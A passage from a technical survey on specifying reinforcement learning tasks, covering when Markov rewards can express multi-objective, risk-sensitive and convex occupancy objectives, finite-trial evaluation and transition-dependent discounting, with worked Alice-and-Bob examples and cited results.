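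For the proof, suppose a Markov reward R reproduces the ordering. The objective depends only on J₁, …, Jₖ, so two policies with the same k expected returns must tie under R. Equivalently, if d is the difference between two policies' occupancies and R₁ · d, …, Rₖ · d are all 0, then R · d is also 0. The occupancies of stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small enough step from a point inside it, in any direction within the space the region spans, reaches another policy's occupancy. The condition therefore holds for all these directions. A linear function that is 0 wherever k others are all 0 must be a weighted sum of those k, so R ranks policies by w₁J₁ + … + wₖJₖ.

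(The published proof uses a lemma that the set of occupancies contains none of its own boundary. That is false once the set includes deterministic policies, which are its corners. But the argument needs only one interior point, and any policy that gives every action a positive probability provides one.)

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about groups in 1955. Suppose that the members of a group and the group as a whole all rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities. In Theorem 1, the rewards correspond to the members, trajectories to outcomes and policies to lotteries. Harsanyi assumed finitely many outcomes and considered every lottery over them, but there can be infinitely many trajectories, and policies produce only some of the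 possible lotteries. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's theorem can fail under these conditions. Their Theorem 1 still holds because expected returns depend only on the occupancy, which has finitely many entries.

A single Markov reward can express the four objectives only in special cases:

- *Lexicographic*: any two rewards that distinguish between policies at all rank them in the same order or in exactly opposite orders. The highest-priority one is then enough. This is the case in the table, where J₂ = 2 − J₁.
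- *Worst-case*: one reward gives the lowest expected return for every policy. Skalse and Abate overlook a second case, in which all the rewards rank policies the same way, so the minimum does too.
- *Threshold-counting*: each threshold is one that every policy reaches or none does.
- *Constrained*: no policy exceeds c, so only J₁ matters; or every policy reaches c, so only J₂ matters; or the two rewards rank policies the same way.

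The lexicographic failure is milder than the others. Suppose the first reward is 1 for a₁ in s₀, the second is 1 for a₁ in s₁, and both are 0 otherwise. Weights of 100 and 1 put the four deterministic policies in the right order. But they rank a policy that takes a₁ with probability 0.999 in s₀ and always in s₁ above π₁₂ (133.9 to 133.3), even though π₁₂ has the higher J₁. Increasing the first weight shrinks the error but doesn't remove it. Alice may accept losing a thousandth of her first objective, provided she knows the sizes of the returns well enough to choose the weights.

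Skalse and Abate explain the worst-case failure by saying that Bob's best choice may depend on how much of each reward he has already collected. That explanation suits E[min(G₁, G₂)] better than the objective they define, min(J₁, J₂), which is the minimum of the expected returns. For their objective, Bob needs no memory if he can randomize, because every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy measure as some stationary one. In the example, choosing by a fair coin toss at every step gives J₁ = J₂ = 1, the highest possible minimum. Bob could learn such a policy without reducing the two rewards to one. Skalse and Abate suggest replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation and adjusting the policy in the direction that increases the approximation fastest. This method applies to many objectives that are nonlinear in the occupancy measure.

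### Risk and the total return

To make Bob prefer the safe 5 to the gamble, Alice can ask him to maximize E[f(G)] for a concave f, which rises more slowly as G grows. If she could find a second Markov reward whose return on every trajectory equals f(G), Bob could use the standard algorithms unchanged.

Theorem 2 rules this out for the usual choices of f. Take two Markov rewards with the same discount factor, which must be at least 0.5. If their returns G₁ and G₂ order all conceivable trajectories the same way, then G₁ = bG₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b positive. Hence, unless G is constant, no Markov reward has a return equal to any of the standard risk-averse utilities:

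- exponential, −e^(−αG);
- power, such as √G;
- logarithmic, ln G;
- quadratic, G − αG², over the range where it increases.

(Skalse and Abate omit the minus sign in the exponent of the exponential utility, which would make a higher return worse. Their result covers both signs.)

An example with three state-action pairs shows why the theorem holds. Suppose the first reward gives them 0, 3 and 10. With γ = 1/2, the steps of a trajectory have weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Just as binary digits can represent any fraction, a trajectory that mixes only the first and third pairs can give the third any share of the total weight. The same is true for larger γ. One such trajectory gives the third pair exactly 30% of the weight, so its return equals that of repeating the second pair forever. The second reward must preserve this tie, so its value for the second pair must also lie 30% of the way from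 its value for the first pair to its value for the third, which leaves Alice free to choose only the zero point and the unit.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the condition on γ is necessary, but it can't be dropped entirely. With γ = 0.1, rewards of 0, 4 and 10 for the three pairs order all trajectories the same way as rewards of 0, 6 and 10, because the first step at which two trajectories differ outweighs all the later ones. Yet no constants a and b satisfy G₁ = bG₂ + a for the two returns. The open question matters little in practice, since designers usually set γ to 0.9 or more.

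A more important qualification is that Theorem 2 covers all sequences of state-action pairs, including those that cannot occur in the environment. Skalse and Abate concede that if only possible trajectories count, a Markov reward in a tree-shaped environment can have the return f(G) for any f. But they object that such a reward would not carry over to a different environment.

The gamble from the start of this section is tree-shaped if Bob plays only once. Each of the states "won", "lost" and "played safe" determines the whole return, so Alice can give them rewards of √11, 0 and √5. Difficulty arises when different pasts lead to the same state. Suppose, ignoring discounting for now, that Bob first receives 0 or 25 with equal probability and then faces the same choice.

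| Return so far | E[√G] if he plays safe | E[√G] if he gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | √5 ≈ 2.24 | (√11 + √0)/2 ≈ 1.66 |
| 25 | √30 ≈ 5.48 | (√36 + √25)/2 = 5.50 |

Bob should play safe if he has nothing and gamble if he has 25. He can't do both if the state doesn't record what he has.

### Paying f(G) in increments

Alice can solve this by adding the return so far, x, to the state. Whenever Bob would have earned r, Alice gives him f(x + r) − f(x) instead, and x becomes x + r. The intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to f(G) − f(0). In the example, if Bob has 25, playing safe now earns √30 − √25 ≈ 0.48, while the gamble earns 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. The new reward is Markov in the expanded state because that state includes x.

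In *Highly Incremental*, Schröer and Katoen (2026) automate this idea for probabilistic programs, which are programs that make random choices. Their transformation adds a variable for the accumulated reward and replaces every reward with the corresponding increment. They prove that the new program's expected reward equals E[f(G)] for the original program. Rewards must be non-negative and f must never decrease, so that no increment is negative.

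One of their examples is a web server that repeats a database call until it succeeds. Each call takes a second and succeeds with probability 1/2. A second version spends half a second setting up a cache, after which each call succeeds with probability 2/3. Both take 2 seconds on average. With f(x) = x², a call made after x seconds earns a reward of (x + 1)² − x² = 2x + 1, and the expected totals are 6 for the first version and 4.75 for the second. Subtracting 4, the square of the average time, gives variances of 2 and 0.75, so the version with the cache is more predictable.

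The same method works for the probability of reaching a threshold and the expected excess over a budget. It also extends to several rewards, with one accumulated total for each, so Alice could use it for E[min(G₁, G₂)]. If f is linear, the increments don't depend on x, so the extra variable is unnecessary, which is consistent with Theorem 2.

Tracking reward totals makes the state space larger. If Bob moves around a 25-cell grid for 30 steps and earns 0 or 1 at each, there are up to 31 possible totals and therefore up to 775 expanded states. Tracking a second reward of the same kind raises the maximum to 24,025. Without a limit on the number of steps, even a one-state program with a reward of 1 at every step has infinitely many expanded states.

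Schröer and Katoen leave to future work programs in which an agent makes choices, because the added variable gives the agent information it may not have in the existing program, which complicates the analysis. This information helps Alice because Bob needs to know x to choose well.

Some utilities need no extra memory. Dynamic programming finds good actions by working backward from the last step. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) proves that, with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, this method can optimize E[f(G)] exactly on the original states only if f is linear or exponential, even if the algorithm tracks the whole distribution of returns. Exponential utilities work because e^(−α(x + r)) = e^(−αx) · e^(−αr), so the past return multiplies the value of every option by the same positive number and doesn't change which is best.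 This is consistent with Theorem 2, because the algorithm multiplies exponentials of the rewards along the trajectory instead of adding the rewards.

### Discounting and the stock

Discounting complicates the increments because a reward r at step t adds only γᵗr to the return. Alice can add the time step to the state too, let x be the discounted return so far, and give a reward of (f(x + γᵗr) − f(x))/γᵗ. Bob's discounting then cancels the division by γᵗ. But different reward sequences now rarely give the same total. With γ = 1/2 and rewards of 0 or 1, x can take 2³⁰ values after 30 steps, which is more than a billion.

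Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, avoid the clock by using a variable they call the stock. It starts at a value c₀ that the designer chooses, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Dividing by γ keeps the stock on the same scale as future rewards, so at every step the stock plus the future return is proportional to c₀ + G. Bob can then maximize E[f(c₀ + G)] by looking only at the state and the stock, if f satisfies a rescaling condition:

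f(γc) = αf(c) + (1 − α)f(0)

for some α that is between 0 and 1 when γ < 1. If the process can go on forever, their guarantee also requires that the slope of f have a limit. Under these conditions, an ordinary reward of αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0), where c′ is the next stock, expresses the objective with α as the discount factor.

The functions x, −|x| and min(x, 0) satisfy both conditions. The function −x² has an unbounded slope, so the guarantee covers it only for processes with a fixed maximum length. Exponential utilities and G − αG² fail the rescaling condition whenever γ < 1, so Alice needs the clock for those.

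Without conditions like the one on the slope, an algorithm that compares options one step at a time can fail. Let f be 1 if the return is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose that at every step Bob can either wait or take a reward of 1 and finish. Waiting one more step before taking the reward never lowers f, since the discounted reward will still be positive. The algorithm can therefore settle on waiting forever, which earns nothing.

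Alice can change the task by changing Bob's starting stock, without changing the reward. Suppose each apple Bob picks up is worth 1, there is no discounting and f(x) = −|x|. A starting stock of −3 then makes him collect exactly three apples, and −2 makes him collect two. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent that could reach various scores on request in the video game Pong. Their neural network takes the stock as an extra input, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each value.

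Alice can also use the stock to maximize conditional value-at-risk, the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. For τ = 1/2, this is 5 for the safe policy in the first example and 0 for the gamble. Conditional value-at-risk isn't the expectation of any fixed function of the return, but for the right c₀, a policy that maximizes E[min(c₀ + G, 0)] also maximizes conditional value-at-risk. Alice can find this c₀ by searching over a grid of values.

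Rewards on the expanded state still can't express some attitudes to risk. Suppose Alice considers any chance of a negative return unacceptable, and a 1% chance just as bad as a 50% chance. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that no such reward expresses this preference, because it isn't an expected utility. Their algorithm can still optimize for it when there is no discounting and the number of steps is limited, because the algorithm stores the whole distribution of returns for each expanded state.

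### Aggregating rewards differently

Another option keeps the states and rewards but changes how the rewards combine. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the discounted sum with other summaries of a run's rewards, such as the highest, the lowest, the mean or the variance. An algorithm can compute these summaries backward, one reward at a time. For example, the maximum of a sequence is the larger of its first reward and the maximum of the rest. For the mean, the algorithm keeps the number of remaining rewards and their sum, and for the variance it also keeps the sum of their squares. The number of states stays the same, but the algorithm stores up to three numbers for each state, or k numbers if the summary is the k-th highest reward.

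This evaluates a given policy correctly in a deterministic environment, but finding the best policy can be harder. Suppose Bob has just earned 0 and can finish with either a single reward of 5 or two rewards of 4. The single 5 has the higher mean if he counts only future rewards, but the two 4s give a higher mean over the whole run, 2.67 against 2.5. Tang and colleagues' equation for optimal policies assumes that one policy is best from every state, which isn't true here.

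In random environments, it again matters whether we average before or after taking the maximum. If Bob has earned 5 and will next earn 11 or 0 with equal probability, the expected maximum is (11 + 5)/2 = 8, but the maximum of the expected rewards is 5.5. According to Tang and colleagues, an early method for maximizing peak rewards wrongly treated the two as equal. Their framework can keep a distribution of the summary for each state, but they leave a full study of the random case to future work.

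They also tested the approach on choosing investments, using the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Their method averaged 1.12 on test data, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two earlier methods. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because there were only five runs and the standard deviations were around 1.

When the objective in a simulated moon landing was the discounted sum of the rewards minus their variance, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended. Landing or crashing brings one large reward or penalty, which raises the variance. This variance is measured across the rewards within a single run. It can be high even if every run is identical, so penalizing it doesn't necessarily make the return more predictable.

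## Objectives that are nonlinear in how often states are visited

The worst-case objective min(J₁, J₂) is a nonlinear function of a policy's occupancy measure, as are the objectives of many other useful tasks. Let d be the occupancy measure multiplied by 1 − γ. Its entries add up to 1 and give the share of discounted time Bob spends on each state-action pair. In *convex reinforcement learning*, Alice chooses a convex function f, and Bob looks for the policy whose d minimizes f(d). Maximizing a concave utility is the same problem with the sign reversed.

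Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, collect problems that researchers had studied separately and write each as a function of d (an MDP is a Markov decision process):

| Task | Function to minimize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | −R · d |
| Spread visits evenly | Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a) |
| Match a demonstrator | Σ (d(s, a) − d_E(s, a))² |
| Respect a limit | −R · d, subject to C · d ≤ c |
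| Learn diverse skills | −(1/n) Σ KL(d_z ‖ d̄), summed over skills z |

The second function is the negative entropy. Entropy is highest when Bob divides his time equally, which Alice might want if she sends him to explore a building before she has a job for him there. In the third row, d_E is the demonstrator's occupancy. In the fourth, C gives the cost of each state-action pair, such as the fuel it uses.

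In the last row, Bob learns n policies, or skills. Skill z has occupancy d_z, and d̄ is the average over skills. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q) measures how far p is from q, so the objective favors skills that visit different states. The divergence is convex, so the minus sign makes this function concave, not convex.

### A corner or a whole face

A fixed Markov reward cannot replace f in general. The possible occupancies form a polytope (a flat-sided shape) whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Suppose f has a single minimum d\*, and d\* is not a corner. Then d\* is a weighted average of several corners, and for any reward R, the value R · d\* is the same weighted average of the values at those corners. This average can equal the maximum only if the value at each of those corners does. So a reward that makes d\* optimal also makes those corners optimal,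 along with every point on the smallest face that contains them. If d\* lies in the interior of the polytope, the average can include every corner, so every policy is optimal under R.

The smallest example has one state and two actions. If Bob takes a₁ a fraction p of the time, the entropy is highest at p = 1/2. As with rock, paper, scissors, a reward function makes that policy optimal only if it gives every action the same reward, and then every other p is optimal too.

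The same thing happens if the demonstrator takes a₁ 70% of the time, or if a₁ is profitable but Bob has fuel to take it only 30% of the time. If the demonstrator always takes a₁, though, the minimum is at a corner, and a reward of 1 for a₁ has the same unique optimum as f.

If f is differentiable, Alice can always make d\* one of the optimal occupancies, though not necessarily the only one, by using the reward −∇f(d\*), the negative gradient of f at its minimum. If some other occupancy had a higher value under this reward, moving toward it from d\* would at first reduce f, so d\* would not be the minimum. In the entropy example, this reward is the same for both actions.

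Convex objectives also have limits. The worst-case objective ranks the two XOR policies above the other deterministic ones, but no concave utility can score both of them above an agent that tosses a coin at every step. That agent's occupancy is halfway between theirs, so a concave utility that gives both XOR policies at least c also gives the agent at least c.

### Turning the task into a game

Bob can still solve these problems with ordinary reinforcement learning if the reward may change while he learns. The method of Zahavy and colleagues uses Fenchel duality, a way of rebuilding a convex function from its tangents. A convex function lies above each of its tangent planes and touches each one somewhere, so its value at any point is the height of the highest tangent plane there:

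f(d) = max over λ of [λ · d − f\*(λ)]

Here λ is the slope of a plane. The conjugate of f, f\*(λ), sets the plane's height and equals the largest value of λ · y − f(y) over all y. Minimizing f(d) is therefore a game in which one player picks d to make the bracket small and the other picks λ to make it large. Once λ is fixed, f\*(λ) is a constant, so the first player only has to minimize λ · d, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward −λ.

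In the simplest version, Alice sets the rewards and each round goes as follows.

1. Alice averages Bob's occupancies from all earlier rounds.
2. She computes the slope of f at that average and gives Bob the negative of it as his reward.
3. Bob finds the best policy for this reward.

For entropy, the reward for a pair is −log d(s, a) − 1, so the pairs Bob has neglected pay more. This is infinite for a pair he has never tried. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid the problem by adding a small constant to every entry before taking the logarithm. With a constant of 0.01 and rewards of 0 in the first round, the one-state example runs like this:

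| Round | Reward for a₁ | Reward for a₂ | Bob's policy | Average share of a₁ so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | always a₁ (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | −1.01 | 3.61 | always a₂ | 1/2 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −0.33 | always a₁ (tie) | 2/3 |

In round 4, a₂ has the higher reward again and the average returns to 1/2. If Bob keeps breaking ties the same way, the average share is 0.505 after 101 rounds. In general, Zahavy and colleagues show that after K rounds the average's score is within order 1/√K of the best possible score, if both players' methods do nearly as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

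Reward is enough here in the sense that Bob can use any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for his part of the procedure. But Alice can't write the task down as the reward from any single round, because each new reward has to be computed from f and from what Bob has done so far. The policy from any single round doesn't solve the task either. In the example, Bob's policy is deterministic in every round, and only the average across rounds has high entropy.

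The changing reward can also help with ordinary tasks. In Deep Sea, a test environment, an agent finds the only positive reward by getting an exact sequence of actions right. Impala, a standard algorithm, performed poorly there until Zahavy and colleagues required the entropy of the agent's state visits to be at least half the maximum, a constraint they enforced through the game. To their surprise, Impala then did about as well as bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm that handles uncertainty explicitly. They describe the experiments as a proof of concept on simple grid worlds.

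The objective for diverse skills isn't convex, so the game guarantees only a lower bound on the best score. The objective's slope still gives a usable reward. Skill z earns log p(z | s) − log p(z) in state s, where p(z | s) is the probability that an observer who sees Bob in s would assign to skill z. With two equally likely skills, a skill earns log 2, or about 0.69, in a room that only it visits, and nothing in a room that both visit equally. Zahavy and colleagues point out that GAIL, a well-known imitation method, minimizes the same quantity that skill-discovery methods maximize. Its two "skills" are the demonstrator and the agent, and the agent tries to become indistinguishable from the demonstrator.

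### One run or the average of many

Bob can carry out the result of the game by drawing one of the rounds at random and following its policy for a whole run, or by tossing a coin to choose his action at every step. Both methods have the same d, so f gives them the same score. But the first method repeats a single action throughout each run, so if Alice wants variety within each run, f doesn't measure what she wants.

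Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to an unstated assumption in most work in the field. Applying f to d means applying it to visit frequencies averaged over infinitely many runs, which they call the *infinite-trials* objective. The *finite-trials* objective applies f to the frequencies in the n runs that actually take place, then takes the expectation. The two objectives are equal if f is linear but generally differ otherwise, just as f(E[G]) differed from E[f(G)] for returns. For a robot that trains in a simulator and then gets one run in a real building, n = 1.

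In undiscounted two-step runs of the one-state example, every run has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, if Bob alternates between actions. If he tosses a coin at each step, half the runs have that entropy and the rest have 0, for an average of 0.35. If he tosses a coin only at the start and repeats the chosen action, the average is 0. All three ways of behaving have the same infinite-trials score.

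Because the state never changes, an agent needs memory, or at least a clock, to alternate. It never needs either to optimize ordinary rewards or the infinite-trials objective, because every history-dependent policy has the same occupancy as some stationary policy.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) gives a more natural example. Bob starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to visit every cell of both. A stationary policy that goes left or right with equal probability covers the rooms evenly on average, but in half its runs Bob explores the same room twice. A person would go to the room they hadn't seen. Bob could do this by knowing only the time, because he gets back to the middle at a known step. If chance decided which room he entered first, he would have to remember which it was.

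In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025) study discounted objectives evaluated on a single run. They prove that in some environments, a policy that can use the time step beats every stationary policy, and a policy that can use the full history beats every policy that can use only the current state and time step.

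How much Alice loses by optimizing the wrong objective depends on the number of runs, n. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues show that the loss is at most proportional to LT√(S/n), up to a logarithmic factor, where T is the length of a run, S is the number of states and L is a measure of how steeply f can change. They also suggest that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long.

That turned out to be wrong for discounted objectives. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) gives a counterexample in which Bob's first action takes him to one of two states, where he stays forever. Alice wants to minimize the sum of the squared discounted shares of time he spends in each state, which again favors spreading out. Suppose γ = 0.9 and Bob chooses by a coin toss. The average shares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, for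 a score of 0.415. But any single run has shares of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, for a score of 0.82, because Bob visits only one of the two states however long the run lasts.

With K runs, the gap of 0.405 shrinks to 0.405/K. The paper proves a lower bound on the gap that falls as 1/K for every strongly convex f, one that curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. The gap disappears if Alice uses undiscounted long-run averages and every policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting, because all infinitely long runs of a given policy then have the same frequencies.

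Judging single runs also changes which tasks Alice can express. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues observe that the infinite-trials objective is better suited to policy orderings and the finite-trials objective to trajectory orderings. But even the finite-trials objective can't express every trajectory ordering. Without discounting, visit frequencies don't depend on the order of visits, so washing a plate and then drying it gets the same score as drying it and then washing it.

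### Finding the best single run

Optimizing a single run is much harder than optimizing the average. Santos and colleagues (2025) prove that deciding whether any policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, even for a smooth convex f. The proof uses the subset-sum problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to k. Bob passes through one state per number and either includes the number or skips it, and the objective is (total − k)², where the total is the sum of the included numbers. A score of 0 is possible only if some subset adds up to k.

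The infinite-trials version of the same problem is trivial. If the numbers add up to N, and N is at least k, Bob can include each number with probability k/N. His average total is then exactly k, even if no single run adds up to k.

An ordinary Markov reward can express the single-run task if the state also records Bob's running visit totals. He then receives a reward of −f(totals), suitably scaled, at the end of the run and zero before that. As with recording the return so far, the difficulty is the number of expanded states, because for typical discount factors different histories have different totals.

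Two sets of experiments test whether optimizing for a single run is worth the extra effort. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues used environments small enough to solve exactly and ran each policy 1,000 times. In a three-state exploration task with six steps, the best single-run policy visited each state equally often in every run. In a 12-step imitation task, where the demonstrator divided its time 1/3 to 2/3, the best single-run policy matched that division exactly in every run. The policies that were optimal for the infinite-trials objective had to randomize, and some of their runs missed the target.

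Santos and colleagues tried larger problems, where an exact solution is out of reach. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations from Bob's current situation, picks one action, and starts again after he takes it. It ran 4,000 iterations per step, with γ = 0.9 and runs of 100 or 200 steps. These are some of the average single-run scores over 10 runs, where lower is better:

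| Task and environment | Random policy | Best infinite-trials policy | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even visits, small example | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Even visits, FrozenLake | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Even visits, Taxi | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Even visits, mountain car | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Imitation, FrozenLake | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Imitation, Taxi | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Imitation, mountain car | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

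Tree search did better in eight of the nine settings tested and tied in the ninth, imitation in Taxi. For exploration in the three larger environments, optimizing the infinite-trials objective improved on random behavior by only 0.02 or 0.03, and planning for the actual run added another 0.04 to 0.09. But tree search needs a simulator, and its table of running totals may become impractical when there are many states and actions.

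### Small steps and large environments

In the game, Bob has to solve a new problem in every round and then average the results. He could instead keep one policy and change it gradually, which many popular algorithms can already do, according to *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*. Methods such as PPO and TRPO improve the current policy a little at a time and penalize large changes. They use only the slope of the objective at the current policy, so it matters little whether the objective is linear or nonlinear. Alice recomputes the reward from the slope of the utility after each update.

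In the entropy example, suppose Bob currently takes a₁ 90% of the time. The reward for a₂ is then higher by log 9, about 2.2. If he fully optimized for that reward, he would always take a₂, which is worse than where he started. A small step takes him to perhaps 85% a₁, where the difference in reward is smaller, and at 50% the difference is zero. Q-learning doesn't work without modification because it searches for the best policy under the given reward rather than the best small change. The paper demonstrates the method on a small problem, a five-by-five grid in which two policies had to differ from each other while together staying close to an initial policy. With neural networks, the method can also stop at a local optimum.

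Until recently, most guarantees for convex objectives applied only when an algorithm could keep a separate entry for every state and action. Lin and colleagues extend them to environments whose transition probabilities depend on a limited set of known features. Their algorithm estimates occupancies through these features, uses the slope of the utility as a reward, and adds a bonus for parts of the environment it has rarely seen. To get within ε of the best score, one version needs a number of runs proportional to 1/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. A second version reuses old runs and reduces this to 1/ε², apart from an error that depends on the class of policies.

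Those rates match the ones for ordinary rewards, so in this setting a nonlinear objective requires little extra data. The results require a smooth utility in which the slope for each state-action pair depends on only a few entries of d. Smoothed entropy meets these conditions, but min(J₁, J₂) does not. The results also apply only to the infinite-trials objective, so the single-run problem remains as hard as before.

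Alice may also be unsure which utility is right. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lets her specify a set of candidates and look for the policy whose worst score across the set is highest. This can make a task nonlinear even if every candidate is linear. For example, if the candidates are two ordinary rewards, the objective is again the worst case, min(J₁, J₂).

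Constrained problems fit the same scheme, with different penalties for breaking the limits as the candidates. The first of the paper's two algorithms converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of iterations, to a point where no small change improves the objective. This is a weaker guarantee than finding the best policy, and it also requires the utility to curve strictly with the unknown parameter. The linear examples above don't meet this condition as they stand, but the second algorithm doesn't require it. Liu and colleagues tested the first algorithm on safety training for a language model and the second on an exploration task, and both converged.

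## Discounting and termination as part of the task

Most of the results so far treat the discount factor as a fixed feature of the environment, but a designer can often choose it, and her choice changes the task. Suppose Bob can either collect a reward of 5 at once and finish, or walk for three steps and collect 10. Walking has a return of 10γ³. This is 7.29 when γ = 0.9, so Bob should walk, but only 1.25 when γ = 0.5, so he should take the 5. The best policy switches at about γ = 0.79, although the rewards and the environment stay the same.

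Alice could undo the switch by changing the rewards. At γ = 0.5, a delayed reward of 50 would make walking the better choice again. So the reward and the discount together convey a task, and Abel and colleagues list the reward-discount pair among the things people commonly mean by "task". But changing the rewards can't always make up for the wrong discount. The earlier task with two deadlines had a suitable reward only if γ was below 1/2.

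### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A constant discount has the same effect on expected return as a fixed chance of stopping. Suppose rewards are not discounted, but after each step the run continues with probability γ and otherwise ends. Bob receives the reward at step t only if the run has continued t times, which has probability γᵗ. His expected total is therefore the sum of γᵗ times each expected reward, which is the ordinary discounted value. In the example, he completes the three-step walk with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the 10 at the end adds 7.29 to his expected total. Under this stopping rule, runs last 10 steps on average when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

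Skalse and Abate mention this equivalence in passing. It holds for expected returns but not for objectives that depend on risk. If Bob earns 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, his discounted return is always 10. If the task instead stops with probability 0.1 after each step, his undiscounted total is 10 on average, but its standard deviation is about 9.5, so a risk-averse designer would treat the two cases differently.

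The equivalence also explains a common mistake in training. Programmers often cut off a run after, say, 1,000 steps just to start a new one. If the learning algorithm treats the cutoff as the end of the task, Bob learns a task in which nothing after step 1,000 matters, even if Alice wants him to keep going indefinitely.

### A discount for each transition

White (2017), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the constant γ with a function γ(s, a, s′), which gives every transition its own discount between 0 and 1. The discounts multiply along the trajectory. If the first transition has reward r₁ and discount γ₁, the second r₂ and γ₂, and so on, the return is

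G = r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

The Bellman equation, which relates a state's value to the values of the states that can follow it, changes in only one place:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Pr(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ(s, a, s′) · V(s′)]

The sum runs over all actions and next states. Standard algorithms only need to replace the constant discount with the discount of the latest transition. To keep values finite, White assumes that under every policy the agent sometimes makes a transition with a discount below 1.

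White wanted to separate the environment from the task so that many tasks could share one environment. Episodic tasks are the main example. In a chain of three states, Bob starts in s₁ and can move left or right, and each step gives a reward of −1. Moving right from s₃ completes the task. Programmers usually add an artificial final state, where Bob would stay forever, and then explicitly move him back to s₁. White instead makes the move right from s₃ lead straight to s₁, with a discount of 0 on that transition and 1 on all others. Bob keeps moving through the same three states, but rewards from later episodes don't count toward the current one. If he always moves right, s₃, s₂ and s₁ have the correct values of −1, −2 and −3.

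The discount has to depend on the transition here. If Alice instead gave a discount of 0 to every arrival in s₁, moving left from s₂ would also end the episode. Bob would then turn back at s₂, because that gives a return of −1, while finishing properly gives −2. She could avoid this by adding an intermediate state for every transition, but an environment with n states and |A| actions could then need |A|n² + n states.

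Discounts between 0 and 1 are useful too. White's experiment used a taxi that picks up passengers and delivers them on a small grid. Every step costs 1 except a successful pickup or drop-off. Turns cost a little extra, and twice as much with a passenger on board. A discount of 0 at the pickup makes reaching the passenger a separate subtask, but the taxi then ignores which way it will be facing afterward. A discount of 0.1 lets a little of the later cost count. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* reports these averages over 5,000 runs of 100 steps:

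| Discount | Completed trips | Extra cost of turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at the pickup, 0.99 elsewhere | 7.74 | 5.54 |
| 0 at the pickup | 7.73 | 5.83 |
| 0 for being at the pickup point with a passenger | 0.00 | 18.8 |
| Constant 0.7 | 7.12 | 4.52 |
| Constant 0.8 | 7.34 | 4.62 |
| Constant 0.9 | 3.52 | 4.57 |
| Constant 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.45 |

In the third row, the taxi picks up its passenger and then repeatedly leaves and re-enters the pickup point, because each re-entry cuts off all later penalties.

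The results are weaker evidence against constant discounts. White attributes their failures to numerical imprecision, not to the objective. Measured by the task's own rewards, a constant discount of 0.8 also did about as well as the discount of 0.1 applied at the pickup. It completed 0.4 fewer trips, which lost it at most 0.8 in reward, but it lost 0.92 less on turns.

However, transition-dependent discounts let Alice express more policy orderings. In the alternating two-state example, no reward with a constant discount could produce the ranking π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂, π₂₁. Suppose instead that the reward is 3 for a₁ in s₀, 1 for a₂ in s₁ and 0 otherwise, and that the discount is 1 for both actions in s₀, 1/2 for a₁ in s₁ and 0 for a₂ in s₁. Then π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₂ and π₂₁ have values of 6, 4, 1 and 0 respectively, which gives the ranking Alice wants.

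This works because taking a₂ in s₁ earns Bob 1 and ends the run, while taking a₁ there earns him half the value of starting again. Starting again is worth a lot if he takes a₁ in s₀ and nothing if he takes a₂, so his best action in s₁ can depend on what he does in s₀. Swapping the names of the actions gives three more rankings of this kind, and varying the discounts in s₀ gives another four. Alice can now express 16 of the 24 rankings without ties, up from eight.

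### Preferences that no constant discount fits

White's reasons for the new discount were practical. Pitis (2019) asks in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* whether a rational designer could need one. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table's second column gives the utilities Alice assigns to seven plans. The third gives the plans' values under a constant discount of 0.9, with rewards chosen to match as many of the utilities as the paper's method allows.

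| Plan | Alice's utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 100 | 100 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −20 |
| Stay high | 50 | −30 |
| Start in the middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Start high, jump twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Start in the middle, wait a step, jump | 70 | 70 |
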